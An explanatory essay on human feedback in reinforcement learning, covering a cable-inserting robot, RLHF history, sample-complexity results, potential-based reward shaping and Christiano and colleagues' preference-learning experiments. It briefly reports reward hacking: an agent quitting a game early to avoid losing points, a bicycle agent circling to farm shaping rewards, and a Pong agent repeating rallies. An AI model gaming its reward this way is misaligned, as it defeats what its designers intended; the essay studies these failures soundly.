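# Human expertise in reinforcement learning: what feedback does for exploration time, safety and reliability in robotics, healthcare and games

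## Learning by trial and error, and the argument for adding a human

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, for the results, without being told which action is right. Actions that lead to high rewards become more likely, and the agent's behaviour improves over many attempts. The method has produced strong players of board and video games, and robots that handle objects with some skill. It is also slow, because the first attempts are often close to random, and attempts on a machine or a patient cost money or do damage. Since the early 2000s, researchers have therefore let people judge, advise or correct the agent while it learns. Most readers will know the practice from chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Much of the earlier work focused on robots, and researchers hoped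 that a little human knowledge would save a great deal of trial and error.

### A robot that plugs in a cable

In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues trained a two-armed robot at the company Physical Intelligence to push an Ethernet connector into a recessed port. The connector catches on the housing if the robot inserts it at a slight angle or too hesitantly.

The *state* is the information the agent has at a given moment. Here, it consists of the position and angle of the gripper and the images from three cameras, which a large network condenses into a short list of numbers. An *action* is what the agent does next. The robot takes 50 control steps a second, and each step needs 14 numbers for the two arms. The agent decides ten steps at a time, so each decision consists of 140 numbers. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training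 changes that rule. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. In the Ethernet task of *Event2Reward* (2026), for instance, an episode lasts at most 300 steps, and a human operator counts it as a success when the connector is fully in the port.

The *reward function* is the rule that scores outcomes, and so defines what the agent learns to achieve. Xu and colleagues used about the plainest one possible. A supervisor marks the end of each episode as a success or a failure; a success earns 1, and everything else earns 0. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*, because it comes only at rare events. Formally, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

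$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ at all steps $t$, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. Since only the last step of a successful attempt carries a reward, the sum shrinks to $\gamma^T$ for a success at step $T$ and to 0 for a failure. The formula thus favours success, and quick success over slow. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, say, plugging in at step 66 is worth about 0.5 and at step 228 about 0.1. It contains no hint about how to hold a connector.

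The agent must find this out by *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to find better ones. At every step, it can instead use what already works. An arm that always repeats its best known movement never finds a better one, but an arm that moves at random hardly ever hits the port, so almost all its rewards are zero and it learns next to nothing. Xu's team avoided both extremes by starting from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements and is trained largely on recordings of people operating robots. The learning agent adjusted this model's proposals and was penalized for straying far from them. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty, performance fell further than when they removed any other part of the method.

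Even under these tight limits, the robot learned a new way to insert the connector. The original model tended to approach the port, back off, readjust and try again. After training, the robot went straight in, and if the connector caught, it kept pressing and wiggled, which none of the human demonstrations showed. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the trained robot's median attempt took 66 steps, compared with 146 for people steering the robot by remote control and 228 for the original model.

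### Where a person can enter

People contributed to that result at nearly every stage, and Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is normal. They call reinforcement learning "fundamentally" a human-in-the-loop activity, even when the agent ends up working alone, and they think it short-sighted to treat it as something a machine does by itself. They divide the work into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and find that people make decisions in all four phases. If they are right, an "unaided" agent is only one that gets no help while it learns, since people have still chosen what it can observe, what it can do and what earns it a reward.

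Human expertise first enters when a machine-learning specialist writes the reward. For the cable, one line is enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that for a robot that helps in a household, it is hard to know where to begin. A badly chosen reward can lead to *reward hacking*: the agent scores highly while failing at what its designers wanted. One of the survey's examples is an agent that leaves a game early to avoid losing points.

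A person can also supply *demonstrations*, which are recordings of someone doing the task. Xu's team used remote control to collect one to ten hours of them per task. In the plug-insertion experiment in *ReF-HIL* (2026), training begins with 20 successful demonstrations.

A person can judge the agent while it practises, like the supervisor who marked each episode a success or a failure. Other judges score single movements or say which of two attempts they prefer. An adviser names a better action, or at least the direction in which to change the agent's action, without touching the controls. In an *intervention*, the operator blocks or replaces the agent's action while it is learning. The operators in *RL Token* could override the robot whenever they chose, and the system stored their movements with the robot's own as additional training data. They also decided when in the task the learning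 agent should take over from the pretrained model. *ReF-HIL* measures how much human help an agent still needs by the *intervention rate*, the average share of steps in an episode that a person controls.

Retzlaff and colleagues assign the last step, approval, to the domain expert, who has experience and authority in the field of application but lacks the technical background to fully understand the model. The expert decides whether the agent is ready, needs more training, or has been working on a badly posed problem.

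*CueLearner* (2025) notes that demonstrations and action advice require somebody who can produce the right action, while a simple score requires only somebody who can tell good from bad. In its own method, which falls between the two, the trainer picks from a few options that indicate how the action should change. A laboratory visitor who could never guide a connector into a port by remote control can still see whether it went in. Judging a treatment plan, however, may take years of training. In what follows, an *expert* is a person whose knowledge of the task lets them judge or act better than a layperson who has had the instructions explained.

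### What the name RLHF covers

Much of this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the term has become synonymous with several overlapping approaches. Unless qualified, it is used broadly here to mean any reinforcement learning in which people judge, advise or correct the agent during training.

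The narrow sense is *preference-based RLHF*, in which people compare two behaviours, engineers fit a *reward model* (a network trained to predict human judgements) to their choices, and the model's output serves as the reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) treats this learned model of preferences as a core piece of the process. In the cable experiment, a person supplied the reward directly, one episode at a time, without a reward model.

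Kaufmann's survey defines RLHF differently again. It includes many kinds of feedback, among them corrections, advice and plain language, but only when the feedback defines the objective. Guidance that merely helps an agent reach an existing objective is excluded. By that rule, the supervisor's verdict on the connector might count, but the operator's takeovers would not. The distinction is worth keeping, however one uses the name, because telling an agent what goal to pursue is different from helping it get there faster.

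*Imitation learning*, which is related to RLHF, trains a policy to copy human actions, so it needs neither a reward nor trial and error. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026) used it to teach a robot arm to insert connectors from up to 300 demonstrations. The arm succeeded in over 90% of insertions across five connector shapes. But pure copying has no way to improve on the people it copies. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a method that imitated demonstrations and corrections was about as reliable as theirs but remained limited to human speed.

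Interactive imitation learning and reinforcement learning can use the same human input. For example, when an operator takes the controls to straighten a connector, an interactive imitation method adds the movement to the examples it copies, while a reinforcement learning system such as HIL-SERL stores it as experience, which the agent evaluates by the reward that followed. *OHP-RL* (2026) gives this difference as the reason for bringing interventions into reinforcement learning, since the agent can then improve beyond the behaviour of the person who intervened.

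### From a simulated kitchen to chat assistants

According to the history in Kaufmann and colleagues, agents were learning from rewards given by people by 2001, and from advice about actions by 2005. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal summarized why people doubted that reinforcement learning would ever work on real robots: training took too long, rewards were sparse, and nobody had a good way to make exploration safe. These worries had led other researchers to add human guidance for both robots and game characters, usually by letting a person give rewards and punishments.

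Thomaz and colleagues studied whether people give rewards the way the algorithm assumes. They built a video game in which a simulated robot called Sophie had to learn to bake a cake, a task with some 10,000 possible states, and asked 18 people to train her using only a mouse-controlled slider that ran from −1 to +1. All but one succeeded, but the trainers did not use the slider as instructed. Fifteen of them rewarded an empty bowl or tray still sitting on the shelf, which makes sense as a hint about what to pick up next but not as feedback on anything Sophie had done. About 70% of rewards were positive, and most trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of the session, before she was behaving correctly. The algorithm could not distinguish hints from feedback on past actions, or encouragement from praise for correct behavior.

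Interactive methods of the following years addressed what a human signal means. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, which was meant to let people without technical training teach an agent by evaluating what it does. Preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, replaced absolute scores with comparisons. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks, in the paper that later authors usually cite as the start of RLHF. The name came later, with the language-model work of 2021 and 2022, which faced a different difficulty. A language model can easily produce endless answers, but no one can write down a formula for a good one, so the comparisons had to supply the goal. ChatGPT, released in 2022, made the technique famous. Work on robots has meanwhile continued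 under older names such as "human-in-the-loop", with human takeover as one of its main tools.

### The argument in four premises

Through these changes the case for adding a human has stayed much the same. Goecks, in *Human-in-the-loop Methods For Data-driven And Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives it almost whole. The algorithms need thousands or millions of samples and are liable to catastrophic failures during training, whereas a person who has seen only a few samples can demonstrate the task, step in before a disaster, or say whether the policy is doing well. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

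1. Unaided exploration takes too long or does harm.
2. Some people already know what good behaviour looks like.
3. Feedback passes that knowledge on for less than the trials it saves.
4. The resulting policy is at least as safe and reliable as one trained without feedback.

If all four hold, then wherever experts are available, their feedback shortens the search without lowering the quality of the result.

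The argument needs only one half of premise 1 to hold. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses both, saying that targeted interventions can make learning on physical robots tractable once exploration becomes "unsafe or unproductive". Premise 2 requires less than it may seem to, because a person can recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. Kaufmann and colleagues say that one advantage of feedback over demonstrations is that evaluators need not be near-optimal performers themselves.

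The economic case for adding a human rests mostly on premise 3. It compares human minutes with an agent's trials, though there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other. It also assumes that people give feedback in a form the algorithm can use, which Sophie's trainers did not always do. Premise 4 is about the finished policy, while premise 1 covers accidents during training. Researchers often assume that the two premises go together, and *OHP-RL* introduces human-in-the-loop learning as a practical way to improve "robustness and safety" in robots, but they are logically separate. Somebody could accept the first three premises and still believe that an agent that learned quickly from a careless judge will be unreliable.

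### Robotics, healthcare and games

Discussions of the argument tend to draw their examples from these three fields, and what a trial costs is very different in each.

Xu and colleagues write that every episode on a robot takes time and every failure means effort and wear. Physical Intelligence reports that training on the Ethernet task took two hours in all, but only 15 minutes of that was robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the rest.

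Trial and error in medicine is limited more by what is permitted than by expense. A doctor may not give a patient a doubtful dose just to see what happens, so an agent that recommends treatments must usually learn from records of past decisions. This is *offline reinforcement learning*, which allows no new trials. Hospitals have plenty of expertise, but researchers usually can't let the agent act and watch the outcome, which is the ordinary way to test whether that expertise has helped.

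In games, by contrast, failure does little harm. When Sophie put the eggs in the oven, the program deducted a point and started her again at the shelf. A simulated player can fail like this millions of times for the price of the computing, and the rules usually define the score, so the case for adding human advice is weaker.

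## Exploration time: what is counted, and how feedback could shorten it

A trial costs much more on a robot than in a game, so saying that exploration takes too long means little unless we specify what we are counting. Knox and Stone considered the cost of each trial in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, writing that agents for driving or investment would have to learn "without numerous high-cost learning trials".

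Exploration time is the experience an agent needs before it finds good behaviour, and researchers can count it in four units. *Trials* are attempts at the task. *Wall-clock hours* cover all of training, including resets, computing and waiting. *Human minutes* are the time people spend watching, judging or steering. *Failures* are attempts that end badly, and they matter most where something can break or someone can get hurt.

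A method can easily reduce one of these and increase another. A hundred identical robots working in parallel cut the hours to about a hundredth but don't change the number of trials or failures. An operator who takes the controls before every mistake prevents failures, but may have to watch the whole session. Halving the robot data for the cable robot would have saved less than eight minutes, because most of its two hours of training were overhead.

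### A ten-step task

Suppose a task takes ten steps, the agent chooses among four actions at each step, and only one sequence of actions succeeds. The agent's only feedback is a sensor reading at the end that shows whether it succeeded. There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sequences, so an agent that guesses at random needs that many tries on average, or about 121 days of continuous trials at ten seconds each. An agent that never repeats a failed sequence needs about half as many on average. No algorithm can do better, because a failure doesn't show which of the ten actions were wrong.

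Now let a person say, after every $k$ steps, whether that block of actions was right. On each try the agent repeats the blocks it has already found and guesses the next one at random. A block has $4^k$ possible sequences and there are $10/k$ blocks, so the mean number of tries is

$$\frac{10}{k}\cdot 4^k.$$

| Verdict after | Mean tries | Time at ten seconds a try | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
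| all 10 steps | 1,048,576 | 121 days | 1,048,575 |
| every 5 steps | 2,048 | 5.7 hours | 2,046 |
| every 2 steps | 80 | 13 minutes | 75 |
| every step | 40 | 7 minutes | 30 |

One extra verdict halfway through makes the search 512 times shorter because it halves the exponent. The sensor needed no human time, but a judge who watches every try spends as long on the task as the robot does. Even so, a judge who comments on every step finishes in seven minutes, while one who comments on every fifth step needs most of a working day.

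In terms of information, picking one sequence out of 1,048,576 takes 20 bits, or the answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The verdict on a complete random attempt is almost certain to be "no", so it carries only about 0.00002 bits. A verdict on one step carries about 0.8 bits, and an adviser who names the right action supplies 2 bits.

These figures hold only if the judge is never wrong. They also leave out the case where someone who knows the right actions dictates all ten, and the robot succeeds on its first try. Step-by-step verdicts are useful only from a person who can recognise a good step when they see it but could not have named it or carried it out.

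### Comparing two failures

In preference-based RLHF, the judge compares two attempts, and early in training both usually fail. How useful the comparison is depends on what the judge can see.

If a judge can tell how far each attempt got before its first mistake, an agent that has found the first three steps can try two different actions at the fourth and have the judge compare the attempts. If the judge prefers one attempt, its fourth action was right. If the judge calls a tie, the right action is one of the two not yet tried, and another comparison settles which. The agent needs 1.5 comparisons per step on average, so 15 comparisons and 30 attempts for the whole task.

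Two failures look the same to a judge who sees only the final result. Calling a tie adds nothing, since the sensor has already recorded that both attempts failed. Forcing a choice is worse, because training then treats a random guess as a real preference. Either way, the judge does not shorten the search for a first success, which still has to come by luck.

Graded scores can convey more than comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives a score on a fixed scale at the end of each episode. In the ten-step task, a score that counted the steps before the first mistake would show where the mistake was. Each failure would then rule out one action at one step, and an agent that remembered this would need 16 tries on average and 31 at most. Elahi and colleagues allow for noisy scores and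 prove that the agent's average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate. However, they assume that the agent knows in advance how likely each action is to lead to each new state, which is a strong assumption for a robot pushing a plug into a socket.

### Why larger tasks need more samples

Most tasks are less rigid than this one. The same action can turn out differently on different days, and several policies may be nearly as good as the best. Theorists therefore ask for the *sample complexity*, the number of episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose expected reward is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For tasks with a finite list of states, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the answer as

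$$N \approx \frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. On the hardest tasks of a given size, no algorithm can do substantially better.

The product $SA$ appears because the agent must try each action in each state, and in this setting nothing it learns in one state carries over to another. The $\varepsilon^2$ appears because the agent averages noisy results, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the $H^3$ to three effects of a longer episode: total rewards vary more, the variation accumulates from step to step, and the agent's estimates must hold at every step at once.

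With the number of states unchanged, doubling the steps multiplies this figure by eight. Random guessing needs far more tries, rising from about a million for ten steps to about a trillion for twenty. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains the difference with a "combination lock", which closely resembles the ten-step task. The right action moves the agent one place along a chain, a wrong action sends it to a dead end, and only the end of the chain carries a reward. With two actions per step and $H$ steps, random exploration takes on the order of $2^H$ episodes. An *optimistic* algorithm, which treats whatever it has not yet tried as promising, needs a number of episodes that grows only as a power of $H$.

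The optimistic algorithm can do this because the agent observes its state, so it can tell when it reaches a dead end. If the ten-step task worked this way, an agent that remembered its dead ends would need 16 tries on average, the same as with a human scoring every attempt. A sparse reward makes the search hopeless only if the agent explores at random or cannot observe its own progress. Human feedback helps most where people can see progress that the agent cannot.

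### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A person who can see progress may be able to write it into the reward beforehand through *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards that point the agent towards the goal. This can easily go wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching its destination. If the designer then adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. By repeating this for ever, it collects more than the 100 points for arriving. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who met this problem in 1998 when their bicycle-riding agent drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

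Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form a bonus must have to avoid this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ moves the bonuses add up to

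$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The starting state determines that amount before the agent has done anything, so it is the same for every policy, and the best policy without the bonus is still the best with it. On the bicycle, a move back now loses the 3 points that the move forward gained, and going to and fro costs 2 points, as it did originally. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

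For the ten-step task, the potential could be the number of right actions so far, falling to zero when the attempt ends. The agent then earns a point for each right action and loses them all when the attempt ends. It gets feedback at every step, and its goal has not changed. But only someone who already knew the sequence could write down this potential, so designers usually use a rougher measure, such as the distance to the goal. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state, the most reward an agent could still earn from it, would make learning easy but is also roughly what the agent is trying to find out. In the racing game Enduro, human comparisons seem to have had the same effect as shaping without anyone writing a formula.

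The theorem guarantees the final policy but not how soon the agent will find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for agents that keep a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as raising the initial estimates by the potential. Initial estimates that are too low can make an agent search for an exponentially long time, while high ones lead it to the goal in polynomial time in a predictable environment. A badly chosen potential can therefore slow learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise attribute the benefit of shaping to the initial estimates and the task's own rewards.

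*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping improved learning speed only marginally over ordinary shaping, but was much less sensitive to how large the designer made the reward terms. According to Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, shaping helps more when an agent is more likely to waste time in pointless parts of its environment.

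### What comparisons replace

Shaping adds to an existing reward, whereas preference-based RLHF starts without a numerical one. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, for a wide class of problems, the lack of a numerical reward does not increase the number of trials the agent needs.

Their method puts an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm needs a score for some behaviour and the functions in the set all give roughly the same one, the interface returns that score without consulting the judge. Otherwise the judge compares the behaviour several times with a fixed reference, and the interface discards the reward functions that no longer fit. For tasks with finitely many states, the number of episodes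 is of the order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, as with a numerical reward.

The comparisons therefore do not change the number of trials needed. The underlying algorithm does all the exploring, exactly as it would if the environment supplied scores. Wang and colleagues point out that fitting a complete reward model first would not avoid this exploration, because unless good data already exist, collecting suitable examples is an exploration problem at least as hard as the original one.

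They count the judge's work separately, and here the guarantee is much weaker. Their ceiling on the number of comparisons is of the order

$$\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how strongly the judge's choices respond to a difference in reward. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is A's total reward minus B's. The curve is steep near $d=0$ and almost flat far from it, and $\alpha$ is its smallest slope. If rewards can differ by 10 points, $1/\alpha^2$ is about 485 million, compared with 16 at the steepest point. This is a worst case, and real judges may need far fewer questions, but as a promise about human minutes it is worth little.

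The flat part of the curve is a practical problem too. Suppose two attempts are better than a poor reference by 5 and 6 points. They beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and telling those figures apart takes many comparisons. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with an algorithm for language models that periodically replaces the reference with its own improved policy. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the range of rewards, whereas in earlier guarantees that number grew exponentially.

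A perfectly consistent judge can also be a problem. If a judge always ranks a finished job above a half-finished one, and a half-finished one above nothing, those rankings don't show whether a guaranteed half-finished job is better than an even chance of a finished one or nothing. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify with such a judge, because occasional inconsistencies are what reveal how strong a preference is.

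Later work has extended these results. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, show that an agent can approach the best policy with a single comparison per episode, even in some tasks with too many states to list. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that when an agent learns only from recorded data, replacing scores with comparisons changes only the step that fits the reward.

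In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show that a score or comparison at the end of an episode is often enough for efficient learning, but that some tasks of only two steps require exponentially more samples with a final score than with a score at each step. They also warn against fitting a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration, because in the worst case errors in the model keep the agent in a region where it never collects the data that would correct them.

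In one setting, the agent can do without deliberate exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model that gives one answer to each prompt and, like the cable robot, is penalized for straying from a reference policy. The paper proves that the model can learn efficiently by acting on its current best estimates, because the penalty keeps the probability of each answer within a factor of $e^\eta$ of its probability under the reference policy, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The model therefore never has to search far from where it started, but this also limits how much it can improve. If the ten-step sequence is treated as a single answer, the model starts from random guessing and $\eta$ is 5, the best policy the penalty allows succeeds about once in 7,000 attempts. The result applies to models that already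 give good answers fairly often.

### Shortening the search without a live human

Unaided exploration takes too long or does harm when an agent guesses at random and gets a reward at the end. This was the first premise in the case for human feedback, but an agent without live human feedback does not have to guess at random or explore on a real robot.

A simulator that ran 1,000 attempts a second would get through 1,048,576 of them in under 18 minutes. This would avoid almost all the hours and real failures without reducing the number of trials, provided the simulated sequence also worked in reality. For the cable, the simulator would have to reproduce how a plug catches on its housing, and for a patient, the response to a drug. Games are an exception because the agent can usually practise in the game itself.

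Another substitute is a policy that can already do part of the task. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) let such a policy, the guide, act for most of each episode and hand over to the learning agent near the end. Once the agent can finish from there, the handover moves earlier. If a guide could perform the first nine of the ten steps, the agent would need four tries on average to find the last step, four more for the step before it, and 40 in total by the time it had worked back to the start, the same number as with a human verdict on every step. Uchendu and colleagues prove that a guide can reduce an exponential search to a polynomial one. The guide may choose poor actions, as long as it reaches the states a good policy would pass through.

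How the guide is used also matters. When Uchendu and colleagues simply started the agent from a moderately good policy, with untrained estimates of future reward, its performance fell and it lost the benefit of the good start. A guide also often draws on earlier human expertise, because engineers may have trained it on demonstrations or written it by hand. The expert then doesn't have to sit through the agent's training, but someone still had to know the task to create the guide.

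Automatic exploration bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states and need no expert. *PC-PG* (2020) tests them on an especially hard pair of combination locks with ten actions per step. Each correct move carries a small penalty and a dead end carries none, while one lock ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solved only the shortest version, which had two steps, and learned to head for the dead end on longer ones. PPO with a common novelty bonus found the larger reward in about half of the runs. The paper's method, which keeps a collection of earlier policies and explores outwards from the states they cover, succeeded in every run at every length.

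This approach suits locks because the agent can make any number of mistakes. Optimistic methods also need a measure of how uncertain the agent is about each action, which Uchendu and colleagues note is hard to obtain when a neural network works from camera images. A novelty bonus also doesn't distinguish an untried action that is useless from one that snaps the connector. A person who knows the task can often tell them apart before the agent tries either.

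## Feedback that defines the goal: comparing behaviours and learning a reward

An exploration bonus helps an agent find a reward that someone has already specified, but many tasks have no specified reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of scrambling an egg, where it isn't clear how to score the result from a robot's sensor readings. Demonstrations don't always help either, because a person cannot easily steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's.

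Agents like these practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, too long for a person to watch and score everything they do. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare clips from a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and fitted a reward model to their answers.

### The training loop

The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the predicted reward. Meanwhile, the system takes pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person. The person picks the clip in which better things happen, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The system refits the reward model to these answers, the agent trains on the updated reward, and the next clips come from its new behaviour.

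The agent keeps practising while the person judges clips. Kaufmann and colleagues list this as a practical advantage of a separate reward model, which is trained on a small set of judged clips and then lets the agent use all its unjudged experience to explore and improve.

Christiano and colleagues took care to hide every other clue to the goal from the agent. They blacked out the on-screen score in each Atari game. They also removed or concealed the abrupt endings when a simulated robot falls over or a player loses a life, since an agent could learn from these that something had gone wrong.

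### From choices to a reward

The reward model gives a number $\hat r$ to every observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. Adding these numbers over a clip $\sigma^i$ gives its total, $R_i=\sum_t \hat r(o^i_t,a^i_t)$. Written with these totals, the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

Totals of 3 and 2 differ by one point, so the prediction is again 73%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

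People also sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the prediction to $0.9\times 0.73+0.1\times 0.5$, or 71%. This assumption matters more when one clip is far better. With totals of 10 and 0, the plain formula gives the worse clip a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so one mistake by the judge would look like strong evidence that the model was wrong. Allowing for random answers raises that chance to 5%.

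Training looks for the reward model that makes the recorded answers most probable, by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{n} \big[\,y_n\log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\,\big].$$

Here $p_n$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip in comparison $n$, and $y_n$ records the actual answer as 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second or one half for a tie. The system discards "can't tell" answers. In the example with totals of 3 and 2, the loss is 0.35 if the person picks the first clip and 1.23 if the person picks the second, so a surprising answer changes the model more than an expected one. The predictions depend only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same amount to every step would not change them. To fix the scale, the researchers normalised the rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread.

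The researchers chose comparisons over scores because they found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. In the robot tasks, fitting the model to comparisons also worked much better than fitting it to the true total rewards, which varied greatly in size. In the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better. Clips were much more useful than single frames, partly because a judge needs a moment to understand what is happening in either case.

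To choose which pairs to show, the system fitted several reward models, usually three, to different random samples of the answers. It then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. The authors call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes the ideal question as the one expected to yield the most information, and calls finding it an important research challenge.

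### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task, and on seven Atari games, using 5,500 per game. Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and took three to five seconds per answer. For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on the true reward and others on answers from a *simulated teacher*, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. They averaged these baselines over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games, but trained only one agent per task or game on human feedback, so a modest difference between human and simulated feedback could be due to chance.

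On the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The games were harder. With a simulated teacher, the agent matched or came close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong, but on Breakout and Space Invaders it improved substantially without reaching that level. Human answers often produced about the same results as simulated answers did with 40% fewer comparisons. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

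The authors did the judging themselves for behaviours that had no written reward. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright each time, after 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, a car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the traffic instead of overtaking it. This is the method's clearest success, because ordinary reinforcement learning cannot start without a reward function.

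The feedback has to continue as the agent changes. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, using a simulated teacher, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the agent pursued that part to odd extremes. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips came from a poor player, so the model had no examples of the situations that a better player would reach. Later comparisons can fill such gaps, but they require a judge to remain available.

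### Fewer answers, but just as many trials

The Atari agents practised for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at the speed of the clips. People gave 5,500 answers in about five hours, roughly one for every 9,000 steps. Christiano and colleagues estimate that their method reduced human interaction by about three orders of magnitude. They also estimate that a run cost about $36 in labels, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing. Asking even fewer questions would therefore have saved little money overall.

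This saving is relative to having a person judge everything the agent does. An agent that learned from the game's own score needed no human judge, and it practised for the same 50 million steps. The authors say they aimed to do nearly as well as training on the true reward, not better. Their result fits the proof by Wang and colleagues that comparisons need not change the number of trials. It supports the third premise of the argument for adding a human, but only where the alternative is constant supervision. The trials were quick only because they took place in simulation, where a run took about a day. A physical robot would need more than five weeks of uninterrupted practice to collect as much experience.

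### Why Enduro and Ant were different

Human judgement also seems to have improved exploration in two of the tasks. In Enduro, the score rises when the player passes other cars, which an agent driving at random rarely manages, so training on the true score went badly. A simulated teacher could not help much because it compared clips by the same score, and two clips without any overtaking tied. The human judges could see one car gaining on the traffic while another fell behind, and they tended to reward any progress towards passing. The reward model learned to do the same, so the agent got useful feedback long before it first passed a car, much as it would have from reward shaping.

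In Enduro, the agent trained on human answers beat the one trained on the true score when both used the reinforcement learning algorithm A3C. However, it only roughly matched the results that DQN, another standard algorithm, had achieved from the score alone. Human feedback therefore made up for poor exploration in this game, but a different algorithm could do so too.

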